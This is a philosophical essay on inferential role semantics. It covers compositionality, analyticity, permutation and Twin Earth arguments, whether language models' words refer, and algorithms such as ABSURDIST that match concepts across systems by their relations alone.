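Suppose someone believes that brown cows are dangerous. This person can infer three things from "brown cow":

- "Animal" follows because "cow" already leads to "animal".
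- "Not green" follows because "brown" already leads to "not green".
- "Dangerous" seems to follow from neither word, because the person doesn't think that cows in general or brown things in general are dangerous.

The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the inferential role of "brown cow", but it comes from a belief that brown cows are dangerous, and apparently not from the roles of "brown" and "cow". If meanings are compositional and inferential roles aren't, meanings can't be inferential roles.

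Fodor and Lepore thought that replacing inferences with degrees of belief, as Field did, wouldn't help. They imagined someone who thinks that very few cows and very few brown things are dangerous, but that almost all brown cows are. Block rightly asked why a function couldn't turn two low probabilities into a high one. To show that the first two probabilities don't determine the third, Fodor and Lepore would also need a second person who agrees about the first two but disagrees about the third.

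Suppose Ann and Bob both believe that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and that ten of the cows are brown. Ann thinks nine of the brown cows are dangerous and no other cow or brown thing is. Bob thinks the only dangerous ones are nine cows that aren't brown and nine brown things that aren't cows.

| Probability of being dangerous | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| A brown thing | 0.009 | 0.009 |
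| A brown cow | 0.9 | 0 |

No function can take the same two inputs to 0.9 for Ann and to 0 for Bob. These single probabilities therefore don't compose.

Block replied that a role in Field's sense is a whole set of conditional probabilities, one for each other sentence that might be given, rather than a single probability. The role of "this cow is dangerous" therefore includes its probability given "this is brown", which is 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Bob. When we consider whole roles, the inputs already differ and contain the information about brown cows.

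Block made the same move for ordinary inferences. If someone infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake", we can include "dangerous if rattling" in the role of "snake". The role of "rattling snake" then follows from the roles of its parts. He can do this because he builds a word's role out of the roles of sentences, so any inference that counts for the sentences also counts for their words.

He defined a function that gives the value of a sentence from the values of its words. The value of a sentence is a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it. The value of a word is the set of all such pairs for the sentences that contain it. To find the value of "water floats ships", one searches the value of "water" for the pair that belongs to that sentence.

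This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means compositionality explains almost nothing about understanding. A person who already had the whole value of "water" would already have the value of every sentence containing "water", including those nobody has ever uttered, so composition would never give them anything new. Block accepted that his function doesn't describe how people represent meanings or build new ones, and he left that to a further, psychological theory. Fodor and Lepore wanted compositionality because it explains how people build new meanings, so they can still demand that further theory.

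McCullagh's *Do inferential roles compose?* (2003) offered a less extravagant solution. A theory could include a rule that permits the step from "brown" to "dangerous" wherever "brown" occurs together with "is a cow". The theory would need only finitely many such rules, because a person stores only finitely many beliefs and infers the rest from them. If the language has words like "if" and "and", the theory wouldn't need these rules, because someone who believes that anything brown that is also a cow is dangerous can apply this belief to a particular brown cow by ordinary logic.

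McCullagh noticed that one could just as well attach the special rule to "cow" as to "brown". Either choice gives the same inferences, so a speaker's inferences needn't settle which word carries which part of the role. He saw no harm in this for a theory that only has to help people interpret one another. It would matter to someone who wanted to locate the belief about brown cows in a particular word or part of a network.

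### Does a place in the meaning make an inference analytic?

In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore replied to the view that every inference involving a word is part of its meaning. They argued that if "dangerous if rattling" is part of the meaning of "snake", then "rattling snakes are dangerous" is true by virtue of meaning. A holist who includes every inference would have to count them all as analytic, an idea Fodor and Lepore called "perfectly mad" in a phrase that Block quotes.

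Boghossian found a mistake in the step from "part of the meaning" to "analytic". If people don't mean *dog* by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "animal" from it, then those who do mean *dog* must *regard* the inference as good. It doesn't follow that the inference *is* good, let alone that meaning makes it so. A holist can therefore include the wart inference in what Maya originally meant by "toad" without holding that toads cause warts. Block reached a similar conclusion by arguing that narrow contents are never true or false by themselves, and so can't be true by virtue of meaning.

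This part of Fodor and Lepore's argument therefore fails. A false belief can help give a word its meaning. So the fact that an inference is central to the role of an AI system's concept is no reason to trust the inference, even if the concept would be a different one without it.

### Can the theory fall back on analytic inferences?

An inferential role theorist could give up the third member of the triad and count only analytic inferences. Roles would then compose, because "brown cow" would inherit "animal" from "cow" and wouldn't include "dangerous". But Fodor and Lepore objected that this makes the theory nearly circular, because it explains meaning by analytic inferences, which are inferences that are good because of meaning. Counting only analytic inferences also makes meaning harder to explain in terms of causes, since one can perhaps describe in causal terms which thoughts lead to which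 others, but nobody has a causal theory of analyticity.

Compositionality by itself supports some analytic inferences. If "brown" contributes its meaning to "brown cow", then the step from "brown cow" to "brown" is surely good because of meaning. But this works only when the conclusion repeats a word from the premise. It doesn't show that the step from "cow" to "animal" is analytic, and the inferential role theory needs inferences of that kind to say what "cow" means.

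Block thought that even the traditional list of analytic inferences was too short to fix meaning. On that list, cats are animals, living beings and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals, living beings and grown-up puppies. "Kitten" and "puppy" don't distinguish the two if every word gets its meaning from its inferences, because they need explaining too, and the two sets of inferences have the same shape. Adding "nothing is both a cat and a dog" doesn't help, because it applies to both words in the same way. To tell them apart, we need inferences like the one from "dog" to "barks", or a link to the way dogs look, and neither is analytic in the traditional sense. This is a serious problem for the idea that a small set of definitions will fix what a concept means.

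Boghossian was more hopeful about a theory based on selected inferences, which he considered the only plausible kind of inferential role semantics. He argued that anyone who believes in definite facts about meaning must accept some analytic inferences, because if two words mean the same, their meaning makes it valid to infer that whatever one applies to, the other does too. Fodor and Lepore seem to accept this. In a passage Boghossian quotes from their book, they imagine a speaker who has learned to say both "dog" and "shmog" whenever there are dogs around. On a behaviourist theory the two words would be synonyms, so "whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be analytic. They think it absurd to reject every theory of meaning for having consequences like this.

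Perhaps, then, Quine showed only that there are no analytic truths that people can know without evidence. Boghossian replied that inferential role semantics doesn't need those. In a later response, Fodor and Lepore said they were rejecting any inference whose acceptance makes a person's words mean what they do. But inferential role semantics is the view that there are such inferences, so assuming there are none amounts to assuming that the theory is false, and the argument would no longer need compositionality or the brown cow example.

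Georges Rey also thinks that Fodor and Lepore rely too heavily on Quine. He separates four arguments in Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction. They concern whether convention can make sentences true, whether every belief is open to revision, whether evidence ever bears on one belief at a time, and whether the notion of analyticity explains anything. In Rey's view, they undermine the assumption that analytic inferences are easy to recognise. The distinction could be real even if speakers can't draw it by reflecting on their words. Finding out which inferences are essential to a concept might then take empirical research on a speaker or a network.

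Boghossian's *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* quotes Fodor and Lepore's book as concluding that conceptual role semantics is false *if* Quine was right about analyticity, which they suspected he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in October 2026, reports that philosophers have become more confident of finding a workable analytic/synthetic distinction, though it remains controversial. Boghossian and Rey give good reasons to think that some inferences could be essential to a meaning, but neither gives a test for which of the inferences a person makes with "toad" are essential.

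### Is a recursive semantics enough?

Brandom rejects a different part of the triad. He grants that his semantics isn't compositional but argues that it doesn't have to be. He requires only that the meanings of expressions at one level of complexity depend on the meanings of expressions at the level below. This makes the semantics recursive, which he thinks is enough to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences.

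Brandom's formal version starts from which claims rule each other out. Someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous sees no conflict between "this is safe" and "this is brown", or between "this is safe" and "this is a cow", but the three sentences together do conflict. Brandom's rule for "and" is that a conjunction conflicts with whatever its two parts jointly conflict with, so "this is brown and this is a cow" conflicts with "this is safe". To work this out, we need to know how the simple sentences conflict in combination, not just which single sentences conflict with each part.

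The rule shows that holism doesn't prevent a finite set of rules from covering infinitely many complex sentences. Its weakness is that it must start with information about which combinations of simple sentences conflict. These combinations multiply as fast as the probabilities in Harman's objection to Field, and which of them conflict depends partly on a speaker's beliefs about the world. Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, also object that Brandom's claim about recursion rests on an assumption at odds with the intended applications of his system.

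Fodor and Lepore attacked the role that Brandom gives to facts about the world. Brandom had allowed that people may need to investigate the world to find out what follows from a new claim. If what follows from a claim also gives it its meaning, they would need to investigate the world to find out what the claim means. But English speakers can understand "apples are red" without looking at any apples, even though they look at apples to find out whether it is true.

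Brandom can reply that people understand a sentence well enough to use it long before they know everything that follows from it. That is surely right, but then understanding depends on only some of the sentence's inferences, so he too needs to say which ones. Recursion explains how meanings combine once simple sentences have them, but not how a speaker who knows only some of the inferences knows what the simple sentences mean.

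### What extra inferences do to a holistic meaning

Of these objections, instability matters most for the idea that adding inferences fixes a concept's meaning. If the meaning is the total role, every added inference makes it more specific but also adds a point on which two thinkers can differ. Suppose two people have a 99% chance of agreeing on each inference involving "toad", independently of the others. With 10 inferences, they have about a 90% chance of agreeing on all of them and so meaning the same thing. With 100 inferences the chance falls to 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. Real beliefs aren't independent, so the exact figures don't matter, but no realistic amount of agreement will make two rich roles identical.

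The same thing happens to one thinker over time. When Maya has only a few beliefs about toads, the meaning of her word for them can change in only a few ways. After she has studied toads for years, her meaning is much more specific, but learning one new fact about their diet is enough to replace it. Further training can do the same to an AI system. Suppose engineers test what a model means by "harm" and then train it on one more task, which changes some of the inferences it makes with the word. If meaning is total role, their tests were about a concept the model no longer has, even if the new task brought its use of "harm" closer to what they intended.

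This undermines the idea that each new inference leaves fewer candidates for what a concept means. That idea requires a fixed list of candidates, some of which training rules out. But if the candidates are total inferential roles, training moves the concept from one total role to another rather than narrowing the list.

The picture still works if the candidates are things a word could be about, such as toads, or toads and frogs together. Inferences can then count against a candidate without being part of the meaning. When Maya stops believing that toads cause warts, she still means *toad*, and her other inferences can still rule out *toad or frog*. But this replaces the claim that the meaning is the whole role with the weaker claim that the role helps to fix what the word is about.

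A holist might answer that a slightly different meaning is good enough for most purposes. Language models give this reply some support. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) considers the instability objection as it applies to these models, which it describes as building on the idea that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Grindrod reports in a summary of the work that the models are impressively stable, and that the changes that occur make sense as responses to subtle shifts in meaning. So holism doesn't imply that a model's meanings change wildly whenever it learns something. But if the meanings are only similar, engineers have to show that the similarity holds in the respects that matter to them. After further training, a model could use "harm" the same way in nearly every sentence but differently in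 the few cases where someone was relying on the earlier use.

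## Can one complete role fit two meanings?

If a word's inferential role only helps to determine what the word is about, even a complete role might leave several candidates. Two words in the same language might share a role, as "red light" and "pedestrian" do in the car's stop rule. Or each word might have a different role, but the roles might still not connect any word to particular things in the world. Extra inferences can distinguish words that share a role, but whether they can also connect words to things depends on what that connection consists in, which philosophers dispute.

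### Three siblings

Ivy, Joe and Kim are siblings. Suppose a system's only relational phrase is "is a sibling of", and it accepts "Ivy is a sibling of Joe" and the five other sentences that pair two different names. Swapping "Ivy" and "Joe" throughout gives the same six sentences in a different order, so nothing in the role of "Ivy" distinguishes it from the role of "Joe".

An exchange like this is an automorphism, which is a one-to-one rearrangement of the things in a structure that preserves all its relations. In symbols, a rearrangement π is an automorphism if, for each relation R and any x and y,

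R(x, y) if and only if R(π(x), π(y)).

Three mutual siblings have six automorphisms, including the one that leaves everybody in place, because all 3 × 2 × 1 ways of rearranging them preserve the sibling relation.

Adding "is older than" to the sibling facts, with Ivy the eldest and Kim the youngest, leaves only the automorphism that moves nobody. Exchanging "Ivy" and "Joe", for example, would turn the true sentence "Ivy is older than Joe" into a false one. If we instead add "is left-handed", and only Kim is, two automorphisms remain, since Ivy and Joe can still change places. If we add "lives with", and all three share a house, all six remain. An added relation helps only if it distinguishes between the interchangeable people. The same is true of added training tasks, whose symmetries we can count.

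### When the other words fix a term

In 1900 the logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a theory doesn't fix the meaning of one of its terms, even given the meanings of all the others. His method is to find two situations that both make the theory true and agree about the other terms, but differ about this one. Suppose the theory is that Ivy, Joe and Kim are siblings and that exactly one of them is the captain. The theory is true if Ivy is the captain and also true if Joe is, so it doesn't fix "captain".

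By contrast, if the theory includes the principle that a middle child is older than one sibling and younger than another, any two situations that match in everyone's age must also match in who the middle child is.

Evert Beth proved in 1953 that a term fixed in this way always has a definition. More precisely, if a theory in first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "every") fixes a term R given its other terms, then the theory implies a sentence of the form

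for every x, R(x) if and only if φ(x),

where φ is a finite formula containing only the other terms. For "middle child", φ could be "x is older than someone, and someone is older than x".

Beth's theorem shows that, within first-order logic, even the whole web of inferences can't fix a word that can't be defined in other words. Philosophers' poor record of defining ordinary words doesn't show that "harm" can't be fixed this way, because a definition in Beth's sense only has to be correct according to the theory, which may contain any facts at all. If the theory includes the fact that Kim is both the youngest and the only left-hander, "is left-handed" defines "is the youngest". Such a definition could be far too long for anyone to find and give no idea of what the word means. The theorem also may not extend to everyday reasoning, which relies on words like "probably" that first-order logic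 doesn't cover.

Even a perfect definition fixes "middle child" only for someone who already has a meaning for "older than".

### Moving every word at once

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument changes the meanings of all the words at once. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates it with three things named Ajax, Betty and Chad, two of which are cats, but the example of the siblings works equally well.

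Let "Ivy" refer to Joe, "Joe" to Kim and "Kim" to Ivy. This alone would make "Joe is older than Kim" false, because it would now mean that Kim is older than Ivy. So let "is older than" stand instead for a relation S that Joe bears to Kim and to Ivy, and that Kim bears to Ivy. And let "is left-handed" apply only to Ivy.

| Sentence | What it means on the shifted reading | Truth value on both readings |
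|---|---|---|
| Ivy is older than Joe | Joe bears S to Kim | true |
| Joe is older than Kim | Kim bears S to Ivy | true |
| Kim is older than Joe | Ivy bears S to Kim | false |
| Kim is left-handed | Ivy is in the group that contains only Ivy | true |

The same method works for any rearrangement π of the things in the domain. A name that used to refer to a now refers to π(a). A predicate now applies to π(a) and π(b) exactly when it used to apply to a and b. Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value. So does every complex one, because "and", "not" and "every" work as before and the domain contains the same things. Button calls this result the Permutation Theorem.

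Adding "is older than" ruled out the automorphisms because an automorphism must preserve each relation. It doesn't rule out the shifted reading, which reinterprets the relation words along with the names. Adding a million more predicates wouldn't either, since each can be reinterpreted in the same way. With ten named things, there are 3,628,799 shifted readings, however much we say about them.

Including inferences about what *would* be the case doesn't help either, because one can apply the shift in every possible circumstance. Putnam reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" applies to cherries in some circumstances, but the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as under its ordinary reading.

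Button also uses the completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent theory in a language with countably many sentences has an interpretation on which it is true and entirely about natural numbers. Fodor and Lepore asked of theories like Block's why a concept with the inferential role of "water" couldn't refer to the number four. The theorem gives their question some force, because inferences from sentence to sentence don't rule out that interpretation.

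As Button explains, Putnam used the argument against a kind of realism that he thought would lead to the absurd result that nobody's words refer to anything in particular.

### Twin Earth, and narrow and wide content

The shifted readings are rival interpretations of one speaker's words, but in 1975 Putnam described two speakers whose words have the same role and different referents. He imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences with "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

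Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that "water" already referred to H₂O before chemists learned the formula, because the chemists made a discovery about water and didn't change what the word meant.

Block tells a similar story about two teenagers, one on each planet, who are identical particle for particle. Each admires a singer named Michael Jackson. The singer on Earth struts, but the one on Twin Earth can't, so a stuntman does it for him. When both teenagers say "Michael Jackson struts", only the one on Earth says something true.

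The teenagers share narrow content, which depends only on what is inside them. It helps explain why they have the same fantasies and buy the same kinds of tickets. Their wide content differs because it also depends on which singer each is thinking about.

Two beliefs can also have the same wide content and different narrow contents. Block's beliefs "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" are about the same man. But if he thinks he is Napoleon, only the belief with "I" in it will make him jump out of the way.

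An inferential role that includes nothing outside the system could therefore fix narrow content completely without fixing wide content. Narrow content is often enough to predict what a system will do. But to find out whether the system is right when it calls something harmful, we also need to know what its word "harmful" refers to.

### Plus and quus

In 1982 Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version of the problem that any record of a word's use is finite. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 might use "plus" to mean addition or to mean *quus*, an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their past answers fit both operations, but the two differ on a new sum such as 68 plus 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

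Here the role is incomplete, so adding examples helps. An answer of 125 is strong evidence against quus, but not against an operation that differs from addition only above a million. Counting the answers the person would give to further sums raises the same difficulty as *blue until the year 2146*, because some of those answers would be mistakes. Also, no one could add numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

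A trained network computes a definite function, which determines its output for every sum it can take in. If it gets most fifty-digit sums wrong, it might be adding badly or carrying out some other operation perfectly. Its outputs would be the same in either case.

### Causes, perception and action

An obvious objection to the shifted reading of "Ivy" is that people say "Ivy" because of their dealings with Ivy, not Joe. This objection appeals to what Button calls the Causal Constraint, the requirement that an acceptable interpretation respect the appropriate causal connections between words and things.

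Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that the shift can reinterpret "causes" like any other word. David Lewis and others answered that the constraint is the causal connection itself, whatever anyone says about it. This seems right, because if causes attach words to things, they do so whether or not anybody has a theory of reference. For an AI system, a training text that describes how "Ivy" gets its reference is different from a camera that lets Ivy's face affect when the system uses the name.

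Button points out that causal theories don't help with things that have no effects, such as numbers, which one could still permute among themselves. It is also hard to say which causal connections are the right ones for fixing reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories on which a word's reference depends on how the word was introduced from theories on which it depends on what people go on to apply the word to.

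Theories that base meaning on a term's original use have trouble with names whose reference changes. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. These theories also have to explain why someone who first pointed at a cat was naming cats and not animals in general. Theories that base meaning on later applications tend to count errors as correct. If pedestrians regularly turn on the car's "red light" switch, these theories may imply that it is correctly detecting *red light or pedestrian*, not mistaking pedestrians for red lights. Neither type of theory works well for words such as "unless" and "quickly".

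Harman's version of inferential role includes perception and action. On his view, people on Earth and Twin Earth don't share a complete role, because one role involves dealings with H₂O and the other with XYZ. A complete role could then fit only one meaning, because the role now extends to the things themselves. But Harman also has to say which parts of the causal chain from a lake to a swimmer's thoughts belong to the role, so he faces the causal theorist's problem of which connections are appropriate.

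Harman and the causal theorist would both say that an added task helps attach a word to something in the world if it adds the right kind of contact with the world. Learning to recognise the siblings' faces would add such contact, but solving another thousand written puzzles about their ages would not. Training on images also adds contact, although how much it changes a network's concepts has to be measured.

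### Combining role with reference

Philosophers use the term "two-factor" for theories like Block's, which leave reference to a separate component. If role and reference are separate, what stops a word from having the role of "water" but referring to the number four?

Block answers that they aren't independent, because narrow content determines a function from a speaker's circumstances to a referent. For "I", the function picks out whoever is speaking. For "water", it might pick out the liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes where the speaker lives. The word would then refer to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, but never to a number.

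The answer works as long as "rain" and "lake" already have their usual referents. If their referents also depend only on their inferential roles, the permutation argument applies to all these words at once. At least some words must therefore be connected to their referents by something other than inference. Someone who can already recognise rain and lakes can then learn from text alone what a reservoir is. On this theory, purely verbal tasks can help fix a word's meaning, but only because other words are already connected to their referents.

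### Natural properties

Lewis thought that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. He called a property natural if the things that have it really resemble one another, as electrons do and the members of an arbitrary list do not. On his view, the best interpretation of a language balances naturalness against how well it fits what people say. Relation S is a list of three pairs, which makes it less natural than being older, so "is older than" refers to being older. For similar reasons, addition is a better candidate than quus.

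Added inferences matter more on Lewis's view than on any of the others. With only a few sentences, a shifted reading could be natural by accident. If Joe is taller than Kim, and Kim is taller than Ivy, then S coincides with being taller, and the system's sentences about age could be about height. Once "is left-handed" is added, the shifted reading also requires a natural property that only Ivy has. Each new predicate requires another coincidence, so shifted readings that are natural for every predicate soon become very rare.

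But naturalness can't break a real symmetry. If "is a sibling of" is the only relation, Ivy and Joe are equally good referents for "Ivy". Naturalness doesn't favor H₂O over XYZ either. It may not help much with "harm" or "helpful", which don't pick out anything as uniform as electrons. And what is natural in Lewis's sense needn't be easy to learn. A network might learn more easily to group pedestrians and red lights together, but this doesn't make *red light or pedestrian* a natural property.

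Button is suspicious of the whole approach. He is often inclined to think that metaphysicians use words like "natural" and "causal" as incantations that end an inquiry without solving anything.

### Borrowing meaning from a community

Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, and they might make exactly the same inferences about both trees. Yet if they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", they say something false. Putnam concluded that their word "beech" refers to beeches because they defer to experts and because their community has long used the word for beeches.

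Kripke, too, appealed to the community, which would correct someone who answered 5 to 68 + 57. But a community has also worked out only finitely many sums, and the permutation argument applies to its language as much as to one person's. Deference explains how a speaker gets a meaning from other people, but not how they got it. This is less of a problem for AI than for language in general, because people's words already refer to things by the time a model learns from them.

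If a speaker borrows reference in this way, added tasks make almost no difference to what the speaker's words refer to. Learning twenty more facts about beeches would improve the speaker's knowledge, but "beech" already referred to beeches.

### Do a language model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this reasoning to language models. They imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

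According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke succeeds in referring to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Language models learn from text with the same history, so their isolation from the world isn't enough to show that their words don't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen compare a language model to someone who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned to converse through a text screen. Most people would accept that this person can refer to things outside the chamber.

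Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because a model might not belong to the speech community in the relevant way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Kripke, a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to defer to others' use of it. Mandelkern and Linzen find a weak version of this requirement plausible, but they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who refer to things without clear ideas about speech communities. They leave open whether models have even this minimal intention.

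If models do borrow reference in this way, then once a model draws enough inferences to count as a speaker, further tasks make little difference to what its words refer to. But then the fact that its words refer to the right things is little reason to rely on it. Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him, and a model's word "harm" could refer to harm even if the model were very bad at recognising it.

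Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give training a larger part in fixing meaning. They begin with Stevan Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. They think inferential role can't solve this problem, except perhaps for words like "and".

On one account, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and has the function of carrying that information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why hearts still exist. Similarly, training can give a state a function by preserving it for the information it carries. Text contains information about the world because the world influenced what people wrote. When developers train a model to give factually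 accurate answers, the states that help it do so acquire the function of tracking facts.

One round of training for accuracy could fix what a model's concepts refer to, where any amount of further text prediction might not, because accuracy depends on the world. Image input isn't enough on its own either. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, refers to what the images show, because its training rewarded only the matching.

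Patrick Butlin also thinks that a system's purpose matters. Mandelkern and Linzen report his argument that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. A system built only to continue text has a purely linguistic purpose. A medical chatbot has to diagnose patients, so it needs to keep track of their rashes and headaches, and it can adjust its use of a word when a patient corrects it. Developers now train most language models further to make them assistants, which can turn a system that Butlin's argument excludes into one that it covers.

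Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training could determine whether a model has meaning, since this stage isn't what makes models so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability and meaning are separate, since simple organisms can have meaningful internal states and an impressive system might have none. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) agrees with them that only a direct connection to things in the world would solve the problem, but argues that it remains unsolved.

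Suppose an untrained model's random starting numbers happened to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two models would respond to everything in the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept, as a consequence of their view, that only the trained model's states would refer to anything. On this view, even a complete internal mechanism, and not just a complete role, can exist with or without meaning.

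They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, and found that it represented whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the player or the opponent. When they changed a square in this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position. This is good evidence that the network tracks the game. But the game has symmetries, like the three siblings. Rotating the board 180 degrees and relabeling the squares to match turns every legal game into another legal game. So the rules alone can't determine which of two opposite corners "A1" refers to.

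Training for accuracy leaves another ambiguity, because human raters can reward only what seems true to them. As long as the raters make no mistakes, the training rewards a model equally for tracking the facts and for tracking their opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about the determinacy of content misguided if theories of content are meant to be scientific explanations. Someone explaining why a model succeeds may indeed not need to choose between these two contents, but someone relying on the model in cases where the raters would be wrong does need to.

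In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly alien. A model trained on data from people might still track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do.

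## Can concepts be matched across systems by their relations alone?

A holist who gives up on exact sameness of meaning can fall back on similarity. Two people with different beliefs about George Washington may still have concepts of him that are similar enough for a conversation. Fodor and Lepore rejected this idea in 1992. Fodor turned the objection into a dilemma in a 1998 passage, which Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) quote in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*.

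Suppose we say that two people's concepts of Washington are similar because both people believe that he was a general and a president. If they hold the very same beliefs, some of their contents are identical, so we haven't replaced identity of content with similarity. If their beliefs are only similar, we have explained similar concepts by similar beliefs, and we still don't know what makes two contents similar. Fodor thought that lists of features have the same problem. To count how many features two people's concepts of a bachelor have in common, we must already know when a feature on one list is the same as a feature on the other.

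A way out would be to measure similarity without comparing any contents at the start.

### From positions to distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a space of possible neural activity. Each dimension measures how active one neuron, or one group of neurons, is. A taste, for instance, is a point fixed by the activity of a few kinds of receptor on the tongue, and two tastes are similar if their points are close together. Two concepts would likewise be similar in content if their positions were close together.

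Fodor and Lepore replied that we can compare positions in two people's spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If one dimension of Joan's space stands for sweetness, one of John's must too, and we are back to the original question of whether the two mean the same thing. Treating each neuron as a dimension doesn't help, because brains have different numbers of neurons and nothing pairs Joan's with John's.

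Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained small neural networks to sort colours into categories. Some networks received the colours in a different numerical code from others, and the number of hidden units (the units between input and output) also varied, so a colour's coordinates in one network couldn't be compared directly with its coordinates in another. Laakso and Cottrell checked, for all pairs of colours, whether those far apart in one network were also far apart in another. They found that the networks' distances were similar, despite the different codes and sizes. This comparison doesn't need shared dimensions, because rotating a space changes the coordinates of its points but not the distances between them.

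This method requires knowing which activity in each network belongs to which colour. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they had shown the networks the colours. We have no such information when we want to find out which of John's concepts corresponds to Joan's concept of a mushroom.

### How ABSURDIST finds a mapping

Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky's algorithm, ABSURDIST, is designed to match Joan's concepts to John's. Its only inputs are two tables, one of the distances between each pair of Joan's concepts and one of the distances between each pair of John's. A large distance means the person finds the two things very different. Neither table records what any concept is about.

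For each pair made up of one concept from Joan and one from John, the algorithm keeps a strength C between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5. It then updates all the strengths together, over and over. The input to a candidate pair (q, x) is

N = 0.4R − 0.6I,

where R is the support from compatible pairs and I is the competition from rival pairs.

To find R, the algorithm goes through every pair (r, y) that uses neither q nor x. If q is about as far from r as x is from y, then (r, y) supports (q, x), and it counts for more if it is itself strong. For two systems of n concepts each,

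R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) · C(r, y) / (n − 1),

where D is the distance in the relevant table. The exponential equals 1 if the two distances are the same and shrinks towards 0 as they diverge. I is the average strength of the pairs that match q to something other than x, or x to something other than q.

If N is positive, the strength rises to C + N(1 − C), and if N is negative, it falls to C + NC. These rules keep the strength between 0 and 1. After 4,000 rounds, the algorithm accepts every pair whose strength is above 0.55.

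Suppose Joan thinks in English, John thinks in German, and each has only three concepts. In both tables, the cat is 1 away from the lion and 3 away from the shark, and the lion is 2 away from the shark. If every match starts at a strength of 0.5, the right match "cat"–"Katze" gets support of 0.57. The wrong match "cat"–"Löwe" gets 0.47, because the cat's distances are 1 and 3 while the lion's are 1 and 2. Competition is 0.5 for both, so both lose strength in the first round, but the right match falls to 0.46 and the wrong one to 0.44. After that, the right matches support one another more strongly and face weaker competition. They begin to rise within a few rounds and end up at 1, while the wrong matches drop to 0.

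### What noise, size and hints do

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the ABSURDIST algorithm on random points in a square. They copied the points to make a second system, shifted each copy slightly at random, and checked whether ABSURDIST could match every copy to its original. When the typical shift was 0.3% of the square's width, it matched all the points less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five, and 92% of the time with fifteen. A larger system has more possible wrong matches, but each point also has more distances to other points that help identify it.

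The algorithm can distinguish two points that have the same set of distances to the other points by using the distances among those other points. It also works when some concepts belong to only one person. If Joan and John share *mushroom*, *fungus* and *spores*, but only Joan has *truffle* and only John has *morel*, it can match the three shared concepts and leave *truffle* and *morel* unmatched.

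The noise in these tests was slight, however, and two people's concepts surely differ by more. With a typical shift of 0.6%, or six units, the algorithm recovered all fifteen matches only 17% of the time, though guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

The algorithm matches concepts much better when it has some information besides their relations. At the same noise level, it got an average of 31% of the matches right in fifteen-point systems. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair a starting strength of 1. The average rose well above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if this had fixed only that pair, because the known match helped to identify its neighbours. In another test, they let the algorithm also compare the points' own coordinates, as if Joan and John could compare the size and brightness of the things they had in mind. Relations alone worked better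 than coordinates alone, and an equal mixture worked best.

### Do real concepts have distinctive relations?

Random points might be easier or harder to tell apart than real concepts. To find out, Roads and Love built three systems from real data (*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, 2019). One came from 840 billion tokens of web text, another from about nine million photographs labelled with the things in them, and the third from about two million ten-second audio clips labelled with their sounds. In each system, two concepts were similar if they tended to occur in similar contexts.

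A mapping between two systems pairs off their concepts, for example the word "dog" with the photographic label for dogs. Roads and Love scored a mapping by how well the similarities in one system correlated with the similarities between the paired concepts in the other. They then sampled thousands of mappings, from wholly wrong to nearly right, and measured whether the more accurate ones scored higher. For text and images, the results depended heavily on the number of concepts:

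| Concepts | Possible mappings | Correlation between accuracy and score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 0.16 |
| 30 | about 3 × 10³² | 0.67 |
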